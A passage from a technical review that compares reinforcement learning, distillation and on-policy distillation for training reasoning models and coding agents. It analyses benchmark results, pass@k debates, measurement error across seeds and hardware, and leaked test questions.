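DeepSeek tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student. The team ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions, and called the result Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these pass@1 scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (RL) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
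| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distillation) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL brought the base model roughly level with Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, but distillation scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the more economical way to improve a small model, and that surpassing existing teachers may require larger base models and more RL.

The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. R1 acquired much of its ability through RL on a model with 671 billion parameters, so the result favors running RL on a large model and training a small one on its traces over running RL on the small model directly. The result also depends on the RL recipe. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, a later RL model built on Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 93.6% on three tests, compared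 with 91.4% for the model distilled from R1.

DeepSeek got mixed results from RL on smaller models. In its early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters wrote longer and more repetitive answers without improving much on AIME. Later, Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, before o1 came out, so its pretraining data should not have contained traces from reasoning models.

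Groups can also apply RL after distillation, a step that DeepSeek left to others. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes RL on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The developers first capped its answers at about 8,000 tokens, which lowered its scores for the first thousand or more steps. When they raised the cap to 16,000, its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps and then levelled off.

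### Reproducing the RL step with 8,000 questions

Five days after DeepSeek released R1, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) published SimpleRL-reason, a small-scale version of the reinforcement learning step. They started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset, with only the final answers. The model made eight attempts at each problem. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, in which a second network estimates the expected reward, rather than DeepSeek's newer algorithm.

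| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 16.7 | 52.4 | 30.2 |
| SFT on the 8,000 problems | 3.3 | 54.6 | 26.5 |
| RL on the 8,000 problems | 33.3 | 77.2 | 48.8 |
| SFT on long traces, then RL | 26.7 | 82.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 13.3 | 79.8 | 43.8 |

RL on 8,000 problems produced a higher average score than that of Alibaba's instruction-tuned model, whose developers had used 2.5 million SFT examples and then RL on 66,000 questions. Adding SFT on long traces before RL raised the average by another two points, although the model solved two fewer AIME problems.

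The low SFT score is weak evidence about distillation if, as seems likely, that run used the short solutions that come with the MATH dataset. A better comparison is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which started from the same base model and scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 and 92.8% on MATH-500 after training on 800,000 examples. RL on 8,000 questions achieved about 43% of that student's gain on AIME and 61% of its gain on MATH-500, measured from Zeng and colleagues' baseline. These shares are rough because each group ran its own tests.

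Some of the RL gain probably came from tidier answers. The base model often mixed program code into its solutions, and training quickly suppressed this, so answers became shorter at first. They then grew longer again, and the model began to reconsider its steps.

### Does RL add ability?

An RL model may score higher because it can solve new problems, or because it more reliably finds solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers compare pass@k for large k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In this invented example, a test has two problems:

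| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many open RL models, including later versions of SimpleRL, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and CodeR1-Zero, a reproduction trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. The RL models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL counterpart by about nine points at k = 128. In their own RL run, the researchers saw pass@1 on the training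 questions rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and to five of six on AIME 2024. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

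Yue and colleagues found no such narrowing with distillation. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its base model at every k they plotted, which suggests that it had learned new problem-solving methods from R1. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues, who recovered most of the gain from RL by steering a base model, but little of the gain from distillation. However, DeepSeek's student had trained on 800,000 examples, so the result doesn't show that a thousand traces would also widen a model's range.

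The pattern still appears in recent work. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 score by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 score from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls its finding "decisive", but these pass@64 scores correspond to 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may amount to a single problem.

### The case for new abilities

Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion have several kinds of evidence, including changes on individual problems that a total score can hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. More problems changed from solvable to unsolvable, so overall pass@256 still fell. On this account, RL teaches new solutions, but pass@256 falls because the model trains too long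 on problems it already solves.

Another argument is that most RL runs are too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training reinforces common solutions and narrows the range of solutions, while prolonged training gives rare ones time to become more common. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL, a project that used prolonged training, kept expanding the range on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

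Arithmetic makes the effect of longer training plausible. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 0.16% chance of containing a success. After 200 such groups, the chance of at least one success is 27%, and a single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. A long run can therefore teach the model to solve a problem that the base model usually fails to solve in 256 attempts (pass@256).

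The stage before RL may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while the usual SFT followed by RL mainly raised pass@1. In agent work, *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of RL, a model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from 16. Neither result directly contradicts Yue and colleagues, because the base model might catch up with more than 16 or 32 attempts.

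Artificial tasks avoid some of the uncertainty about what a model saw in pretraining. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites experiments in which pass@k improved substantially after RL on tasks such as Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offer a remedy for questions on which every attempt fails. They let the model try each training problem 256 times and sorted the problems by when it first succeeded. They selected ten that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved, had a teacher write traces for these 20, and trained the model on the traces with SFT. They then ran RL on a suitable range of problems. They repeated the cycle three times, which implies about 60 teacher traces.

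Averaged over five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method also changes which problems the model trains on, so the traces may not account for the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that a few dozen traces can help a great deal if they cover problems where RL has nothing to learn from.

Yue and colleagues' account best fits small reproductions, where a short reinforcement learning run on a few thousand questions mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find. The evidence for new abilities comes mainly from longer runs, special task selection or some help from a teacher.

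### RL for agents

Raoof and colleagues tested how SFT and RL work together in agents. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 of the teacher's trajectories for SWE-Smith bugs, then ran RL on pymethods2test, a collection of short programming problems in which the agent writes one Python function and the software tests it.

| Training | SWE-Bench Verified-100 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
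|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| RL only | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| SFT only | 23.7 | 14.8 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 35.7 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 21.7 |

RL without SFT barely changed the average. The untrained model rarely completed a task in this harness, so most groups of attempts probably contained no success and gave it nothing to learn from. After SFT, RL added 6.6 points. On the SWE-Bench sample, the agent solved 18 tasks it had previously failed and failed only one it had previously solved.

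The model trained with SFT and RL averaged 27.9% across all seven agent benchmarks, compared with 27.4% for the same starting model after SFT on 100,000 trajectories. Near-identical RL runs differed by up to two points, so this is a tie. The larger SFT set gave better results on the full SWE-Bench Verified (38.9% against 31.9%), while RL gave better results on Terminal-Bench (13.5% against 10.9%) and function calling (71.5% against 65.9%).

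On average, RL thus made up for about 90,000 teacher trajectories, but the agent had to generate its own trajectories. It made 24,576 attempts over 48 steps, 512 per step, which took about 1,100 GPU-hours. Raoof and colleagues list 5,000 RL tasks, but at 64 tasks per step the run can have used at most 3,072.

They conclude that "undertrained" SFT models benefit more from RL. Their results support a light SFT stage over none. To show that a light stage is also better than a heavy one, they would need to apply the same RL to the model trained on 100,000 trajectories.

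The average score on the three benchmarks also depended on the source of the RL tasks, ranging from 14.1% to 21.7% across eight sources. Pymethods2test gave the highest average, although it had ranked 85th of 95 as a source for SFT. SWE-Smith, the best SFT source, did not improve the model when Raoof and colleagues used it for RL, perhaps because the model had already trained on its tasks. A ranking of datasets for SFT is therefore a poor guide to choosing tasks for RL.

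The successful run was also unstable. Its average reward peaked at about 0.51 and later fell to 0.13, as the agent spent so long thinking that about 80% of its attempts ran out of time. The published scores come from a checkpoint saved before the drop. Groups repeating this work need to monitor the run and save checkpoints often.

### The student writes and the teacher grades

On-policy distillation combines parts of both methods. The student writes its own attempt, as in RL, and a teacher then grades every token. This is distillation in the older sense, because it uses the teacher's token probabilities. *Muted Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to agents, defines the advantage of a token *c*<sub>t</sub> in a way that amounts to

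$$
A_t = \log \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(c_t)}{P_{\text{student}}(c_t)}
$$

where the two values of *P* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the token, given the question and everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student answers "What is 7 + 5?" with a wrong guess and a correction. The probabilities are again invented, and the last column assumes that two of four attempts were correct.

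| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage, on-policy distillation | Advantage, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "13" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 | +1.00 |
| "Wait" | 0.05 | 0.60 | +2.48 | +1.00 |
| "12" | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 | +1.00 |
| end marker | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 | +1.00 |

When an attempt ends correctly, RL reinforces all of it, including the wrong guess. The teacher's grades discourage the guess and strongly encourage the correction. The student also practises recovering from its own mistakes, which may never appear in a teacher's traces. This method requires a teacher that reports probabilities for the student's text, so a service that returns only finished answers can't be used.

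Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American start-up published in October 2025, cites Alibaba's results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training after the first SFT stage | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |

On-policy distillation reached a higher score with a tenth of the compute, not counting the training of the teacher.

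Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the gains from on-policy distillation with open data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four attempts each. Thinking Machines extrapolated from the SFT results to estimate that SFT alone would need about two million examples to reach 70%. It estimated that on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute than SFT if the teacher's traces already existed, and 30 times less if the compute for generating them was included.

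That saving applies only to the last ten points. If we include the compute for the first 400,000 examples on both sides, the published figures imply a saving of about 3.5 to 4.4 times. The estimate for SFT is also an extrapolation from 400,000 examples to two million, more than OpenThoughts3 contains. The teacher in the actual run was Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the same base model, which may be easier for the student to imitate than an unrelated model.

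In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps, while RL had taken 70. It came close to the same score even when trained on a single mathematics question, with 5,120 attempts in total. Very few questions can evidently be enough when the teacher grades every token and differs from the student only by a round of RL.

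By 2026, large developers had widely adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which learned from more than ten specialized teachers. Small groups can use the method too. In an initial run reported in LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on a single eight-GPU machine learned to reason more briefly without losing performance. The Miles software can also combine the teacher's grades with an RL reward.

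In on-policy distillation, as in RL, the student can learn only from text it writes. Thinking Machines therefore recommends starting with SFT, which can make new kinds of text likely enough for the student to produce them.

### How many examples each method needs

Imitation trains a model on a teacher's traces, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. A single count of examples can therefore mislead, so the table lists traces and attempts separately. The figures for R1-Zero are derived from DeepSeek's training schedule.

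| Run | Teacher's traces | Questions for the model's own attempts | Model's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleRL-reason, RL only | 0 | 8,000 | 64,000 per pass |
| R1-Zero | 0 | about 208,000 | 5.3 million |
| Raoof and colleagues, SFT then RL | 10,000 | at most 3,072 | 24,576 |
| Thinking Machines, SFT then on-policy distillation | 400,000 | 77,000 | about 307,000 |

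RL needs no teacher's traces if the starting model already solves some of the questions, but the model still trains on a large amount of text. If it solves almost none, as in Raoof and colleagues' agent tasks, it has to do some imitation first. Imitating 10,000 trajectories was enough for RL to work there, and the two stages together matched SFT on ten times as many trajectories. No comparable experiment shows whether a 32-billion-parameter agent would need the same number.

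On-policy distillation reduces the number of additional examples needed more sharply. In Thinking Machines' run, training on 77,000 prompts matched the estimated effect of 1.6 million further SFT examples. The run still began with SFT on 400,000 examples, and Thinking Machines did not report how the method performs after SFT on only a few thousand.

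## Independent re-tests and the size of the measurement error

One year's AIME has 30 questions. If a model's true score is *p*, meaning its average over all questions of this kind, the standard error of its score on a single run is

$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}
$$

For a true score of 50%, that is 9.1 percentage points, so a single run could easily give anything from 32% to 68%. Sampling several attempts per question removes only part of this error. Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 30 questions, never solves another 10, and solves the remaining 10 half the time. Its average is 50%, and the error has two parts:

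| Attempts per question | Error from the attempts | Error from the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

More attempts at the same 30 questions give a more precise estimate of how the model does on those questions, but not of how it would do on another 30. Only testing it on more questions can reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

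The study by Hariri and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University shows both effects. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, four separate times, with 80 attempts at each of 186 contest problems. The average scores were between 62.8% and 63.5%, so repetition had almost eliminated the first error. In another of their tests, the best model made 80 attempts at each of 120 questions and scored 75.6%, but the 95% interval still ran from 68.8% to 82.2%. With only 30 questions, the interval would be about twice as wide.

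Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of the second error, because both models answer the same hard questions. If training raises the success rate by 40 points on 10 of the 30 questions and leaves the other 20 unchanged, the average gain is 13.3 points. The standard error from the choice of questions is then 3.4 points for the gain, compared with 7.5 for a single score.

### Seeds, settings and hardware

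Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a score changes when the model stays the same. They used nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters: two of DeepSeek's students, s1.1-7B, OpenThinker-7B and five models that other groups made by applying RL to DeepSeek's smallest student. The table gives the largest changes they report on small mathematics contests.

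| What they varied | Largest change in points |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature | 15 |
| Top-p | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |
| Testing software | 4.5 |

The random seed determines which tokens the software draws. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 must be the range between the best and worst runs, since the standard deviation on a test of 30 independent questions can't exceed 9.1. In their main results, the standard deviation on AIME is mostly between 2 and 7 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

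Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made scores less stable. Published scores rarely come from the same settings. For example, DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6 and 64 attempts, while the OpenThoughts project used 0.7 and five attempts for OpenThinker-32B.

Hardware affects scores because different GPUs round numbers slightly differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the trace then diverges. Chance alone would spread the averages from five clusters over about four points, so hardware probably explains only part of the 8-point difference. Scores also depend on the testing software's prompts and how it finds the final answer. On AIME 2024, s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7%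 with another, while DeepSeek's smallest student scored 26.6% with both. Leaving out the chat template, the standard markers around a question, lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, and a low cap on answer length lowered those of the reasoning models.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RL under one protocol

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested a larger set of models, all with the same software and type of GPU, and chose the best sampling settings for each. They ran AIME ten times and the larger benchmarks three times. The table gives their results for students based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the standard deviation across runs for AIME.

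| Student | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 | 38.7 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0 ± 3.2 | 21.0 ± 5.5 | 80.8 | 48.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3 ± 4.3 | 18.0 ± 4.8 | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 | 55.6 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 53.0 ± 4.6 | 41.0 ± 5.0 | 81.6 | 46.9 |

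The gains from supervised fine-tuning remained in re-tests. Even 1,000 traces improved this small model on all four tests, and the largest dataset produced the highest AIME scores. Going from 1,000 to 17,000 traces made no clear difference on AIME but added about four points on each of the two larger tests.

OpenThinker2's results are harder to interpret. It gained 22.5 points over OpenThinker on AIME 2024 but lost 6.7 on the easier MATH-500 and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, suggesting that the project selected its data to do well on particular benchmarks. But a model that improves so much on hard problems would not normally get worse at easy ones, so the test may have been at fault. For example, the software may have been unable to read the format of some answers.

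The researchers also found that training on the 1,000 s1.1 traces raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 5.7 points and pass@10, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts, by 13.5 points. A small dataset can therefore do more than make a model reliable at problems it already solves occasionally. But ten attempts are too few to show that the starting model would never solve the additional problems.

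Most of the RL models did worse than their developers had reported. The three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek student they started from. Their developers had claimed gains of 10 to 15 points. Of the RL models built on that student, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks, with a gain of about 8 points on each AIME contest.

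RL on base models produced larger gains, but some did not carry over to new questions. For LIMR, the group behind LIMO trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,389 questions selected from a pool of 8,523, and found this at least as good as training on the full pool. In the re-test, LIMR scored 10.0 points above its base model on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the strongest of the models trained this way, scoring higher than Alibaba's instruction-tuned model on five of six benchmarks.

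Weak baselines had also exaggerated some gains. Zeng and colleagues reported that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by almost 25 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.3% and a later version of SimpleRL at 76.9%, a gain of 12.6 points, or about half as much.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT is the more mature method. Their results support this as a description of the models available in early 2025, but don't compare the two methods directly. Most of the SFT students learned from a much stronger teacher, while many of the RL models started from a student that had already learned from one and had less room to improve.

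### The Case Western results

Hariri and colleagues released 1,403,520 sampled attempts, including 192,000 from the test most relevant here. In that test, 20 model configurations made 80 attempts at each of 120 questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BrUMO 2025. All used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives the results for the open reproductions and, for comparison, DeepSeek's smallest student.

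| Model | Examples | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker2-32B | 1 million | 59.8 | 76.8 | 82.5 |
| LIMO-v2 (32B) | 800 | 53.5 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | 350,000 | 43.7 | 65.7 | 78.3 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 1.2 million | 43.4 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 800,000 | 25.3 | 47.5 | 64.2 |
| Sky-T1-32B-Flash | 17,000, plus preference pairs | 25.3 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
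| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 18.4 | 36.2 | 54.2 |

The first two rows are the best independent comparison of a very small and a very large dataset, because both models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. OpenThinker2 led by 6.3 points with one attempt per problem, but after 80 attempts each model had solved 99 of the 120 problems. In the groups' own AIME 2024 results, OpenThinker2 had led the original LIMO by almost 20 points. The lead may have shrunk partly because the questions were different and LIMO's dataset had been revised. The tie at 80 attempts fits the elicitation hypothesis, since the million examples seem to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve more problems.

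Differences in training recipe and model size can easily matter more than the number of training examples. OpenThinker3-1.5B matched a student almost five times its size and scored 18 points higher than DeepSeek's student of the same size. Sky-T1-32B-Flash, a version of Sky-T1 trained further to shorten its answers, did no better on a single attempt than DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student.

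Hariri and colleagues also ran 27 models on two much larger tests, with one attempt at each question. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions that mostly require logic or careful tracking of details.

| Model | Examples | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| LIMO | 817 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
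| s1.1-32B | 1,000 | 64.2 | 41.5 |
| Sky-T1-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | 17,000 | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 66.6 | 75.3 |

With so many questions, the standard error is only about half a point. On this evidence, training on reasoning traces added almost nothing to the models' academic knowledge, and LIMO's 817 examples helped about as much on BIG-Bench Hard as OpenThinker's 114,000. But using more questions does not correct errors in how the software extracts answers. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 6.7% on MMLU-Pro, less than it would get by guessing among ten options, so the software must often have failed to find its answer. The low BIG-Bench Hard score for s1.1 may have a similar cause.

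### Recovering from a misleading start

Ordinary benchmarks let a model write its whole trace alone. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether a model could recover when unrelated reasoning was inserted into its trace. They took a problem that the model could solve, kept the first part of its trace, and added the opening fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different problem. The model counted as recovered if it continued from there to the right answer to the original problem.

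The table shows five of their 15 models. The recovery rates come from problems that all 15 had solved in eight out of eight attempts.

| Model | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 |

Although LIMO solved problems well on its own, it recovered worst of all the models. Its small dataset can't be the whole explanation, because AM-Thinking, the best model on the benchmarks, recovered almost as badly after training on 2.84 million examples and then with RL. Most models recovered much better when the researchers kept the first paragraph of the original trace, which usually restates the question. LIMO and AM-Thinking also improved, but stayed below 60%.

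To isolate the effect of dataset size, Li and Goyal trained Qwen2.5-3B on sets of 600, 800, 8,000 and 8,800 examples and tested checkpoints saved during training. With the two small sets, recovery rates differed greatly between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores, though they were not always worse than with the larger sets. With the larger sets, the rates hardly varied. A group that trains on a few hundred examples and picks its checkpoint by benchmark score therefore has little control over how well its model recovers.

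Recovery also depended on the teacher. Students of AM-Thinking recovered less often than students of QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although all of them had trained only on correct traces. RL on 8,000 mathematics problems then raised the recovery rates of AM-Thinking's students by 15 to 29 points, but their benchmark scores by only 5 to 8.

### Leaked test questions

A model may also score well because the test was in its pretraining data. The main evidence about Qwen2.5 comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. The model completed more than half of the questions word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer than one in twenty. Qwen's rate fell to about zero on problems published after Qwen2.5's release. MATH-500 had been public for years, so the questions probably reached the pretraining data through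 ordinary web pages.

This leak makes high MATH-500 scores from students trained from Qwen models doubtful as evidence of reasoning. It affects comparisons between datasets less, because all students trained from the same model start with the same advantage. It could still make small datasets look more effective than they are if training on them works partly by helping the model recall the test.

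Groups that reproduce reasoning models try to keep test questions out of their training data. For Open R1, Hugging Face adopted the rule that Muennighoff and colleagues had used for s1, which removes any training question that shares eight consecutive words with a test question. The rule catches copies but misses paraphrases. For example, "What is the smallest positive integer with exactly twelve divisors?" and "Find the least natural number that has exactly twelve divisors" share only three consecutive words. Filtering the new data also does not help if the starting model or the teacher has already seen the test questions.

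Testing on newer questions is a better safeguard against leaked questions. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after the release of both Qwen2.5 and R1, so neither model can have been trained on its questions. In the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, s1.1-7B gained 13.7 points on AIME 2025 and only 6.7 on AIME 2024, whereas leaked questions would have produced a larger gain on AIME 2024.

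### Two baselines for one agent

Agent tests have a further source of error, because scores also depend on the harness and the computer environment. This error can be large. For Qwen3-32B without further training, Open Thoughts reported a baseline of 5.7% on SWE-Bench Verified in December 2025 and 26.7% in June 2026.

The later score comes from the 100-task sample, but sampling can't explain the change. A score of 5.7% on the full benchmark is about 28 solved tasks, and a sample of one fifth should contain about six of them. For a score of 26.7%, the sample would have to contain nearly all 28. The December model card does not give a number of runs. The June scores are averages of three runs, but averaging does not by itself raise a score.

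In the later results from Raoof and colleagues, the smaller Qwen3-8B also rose, from 0.7% to 5.3% on SWE-Bench and from 0.0% to 1.5% on Terminal-Bench. A change in the test setup is therefore more likely than luck, but the project has not said what changed. OpenThinkerAgent-32B gained 29 points on SWE-Bench from training if the June baseline is right, and 50 if the December one is.

### Which effects of data quantity are larger than the error

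The table compares some of the main claims with the error from repeated runs. The error for s1 is based on an assumed standard deviation of 5 points per run, which is typical of the re-tests.

| Comparison | Test | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples or none, 7B student | AIME 2025, ten runs | +13.7 | 2.0 |
| 17,000 or 1,000 | AIME 2025, ten runs | −3.0 | 2.3 |
| 114,000 or 17,000 | AIME 2025, ten runs | +8.0 | 2.1 |
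| 1 million or 114,000 | AIME 2025, ten runs | +15.0 | 2.1 |
| s1K or 1,000 random questions | AIME 2024, one run | +13.3 | about 7 |
| 1,000 agent trajectories or 316 | SWE-Bench sample, three runs | +2.7 | about 2.3 |
| 100,000 agent trajectories or 1,000 | SWE-Bench sample, three runs | +36.7 | about 2.4 |

Differences of less than about twice the standard error could easily be due to chance. By that standard, a thousand traces improve a model, and very large datasets work better than small ones for 7-billion-parameter students and for agents. The choice of questions adds a few more points of error to the AIME rows, so the 8-point gain from 17,000 to 114,000 examples is less certain than the others. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs on the same data, which few groups have measured.

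The advantage of s1K over random questions is within the measurement error, and so are most differences between neighboring sizes in a sweep. At 32 billion parameters, a model trained on a million examples leads one trained on LIMO's 800 by 6.3 points, which is near the smallest difference that 120 questions can detect. Comparisons between scores from different groups need an even wider margin, because averaging over more runs does not remove differences in settings or software. LIMO's reported 7-point lead over a model trained on 114,000 examples is smaller than the change that temperature alone can produce.

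## What stands between these models and production use

Research groups built most open reproductions to study training, not to serve customers. Hugging Face started Open R1 to supply the missing pieces of DeepSeek's pipeline so that anyone could reproduce and extend it, and it describes the repository as a work in progress. It recommends its 7-billion-parameter student for research on reinforcement learning and on using extra computation while answering. Raoof and colleagues kept Qwen3 as their starting model after other groups had moved to the newer Qwen3.5, because switching would have made their experiments hard to compare with one another. A company building a product would instead start from the strongest model it could get.

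OpenThinkerAgent-32B leads other open-data agents trained from Qwen3 or earlier models, but commercial and larger open-weight models had scored well above it before it was released. The table uses each developer's published scores.

| Model | Released | SWE-Bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | June 2026 | 54.0 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | December 2025 | 73.8 | 41.0 |
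| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 80.9 | 59.3 |

The developers used different harnesses, so the gaps are approximate. OpenThinkerAgent was distilled from a compressed version of GLM-4.7 and remains about 20 points behind GLM-4.7 on software repair. Zhipu and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

A 54% success rate is more limiting in a product than it looks on a leaderboard, because one job can involve several tasks. If a job consists of five independent tasks of this difficulty, the agent would complete all five about 5% of the time (0.54⁵). With an 80.9% success rate, it would do so about 35% of the time. On the benchmarks that Raoof and colleagues held back during development, OpenThinkerAgent scored 85.9% for calling software functions correctly, but 47.8% on medical records, 44.0% on financial research and 23.6% on GAIA, a test of general assistance. Someone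 would have to check its work in all of these fields.

A product also has to do things that these benchmarks barely measure, such as following a requested format, declining dangerous requests and stopping in reasonable time. DeepSeek added general examples and a final round of RL to R1's training for this purpose, but many reproductions copy only the reasoning examples.

### What training on reasoning can damage

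Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, agent planning and instruction following. Most models that had improved in mathematics showed little of that improvement elsewhere. To look for the cause, they trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, with either SFT or RL. The models trained with RL generally kept their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some of them. SFT also caused larger shifts in the models' internal representations and in the words they produced.

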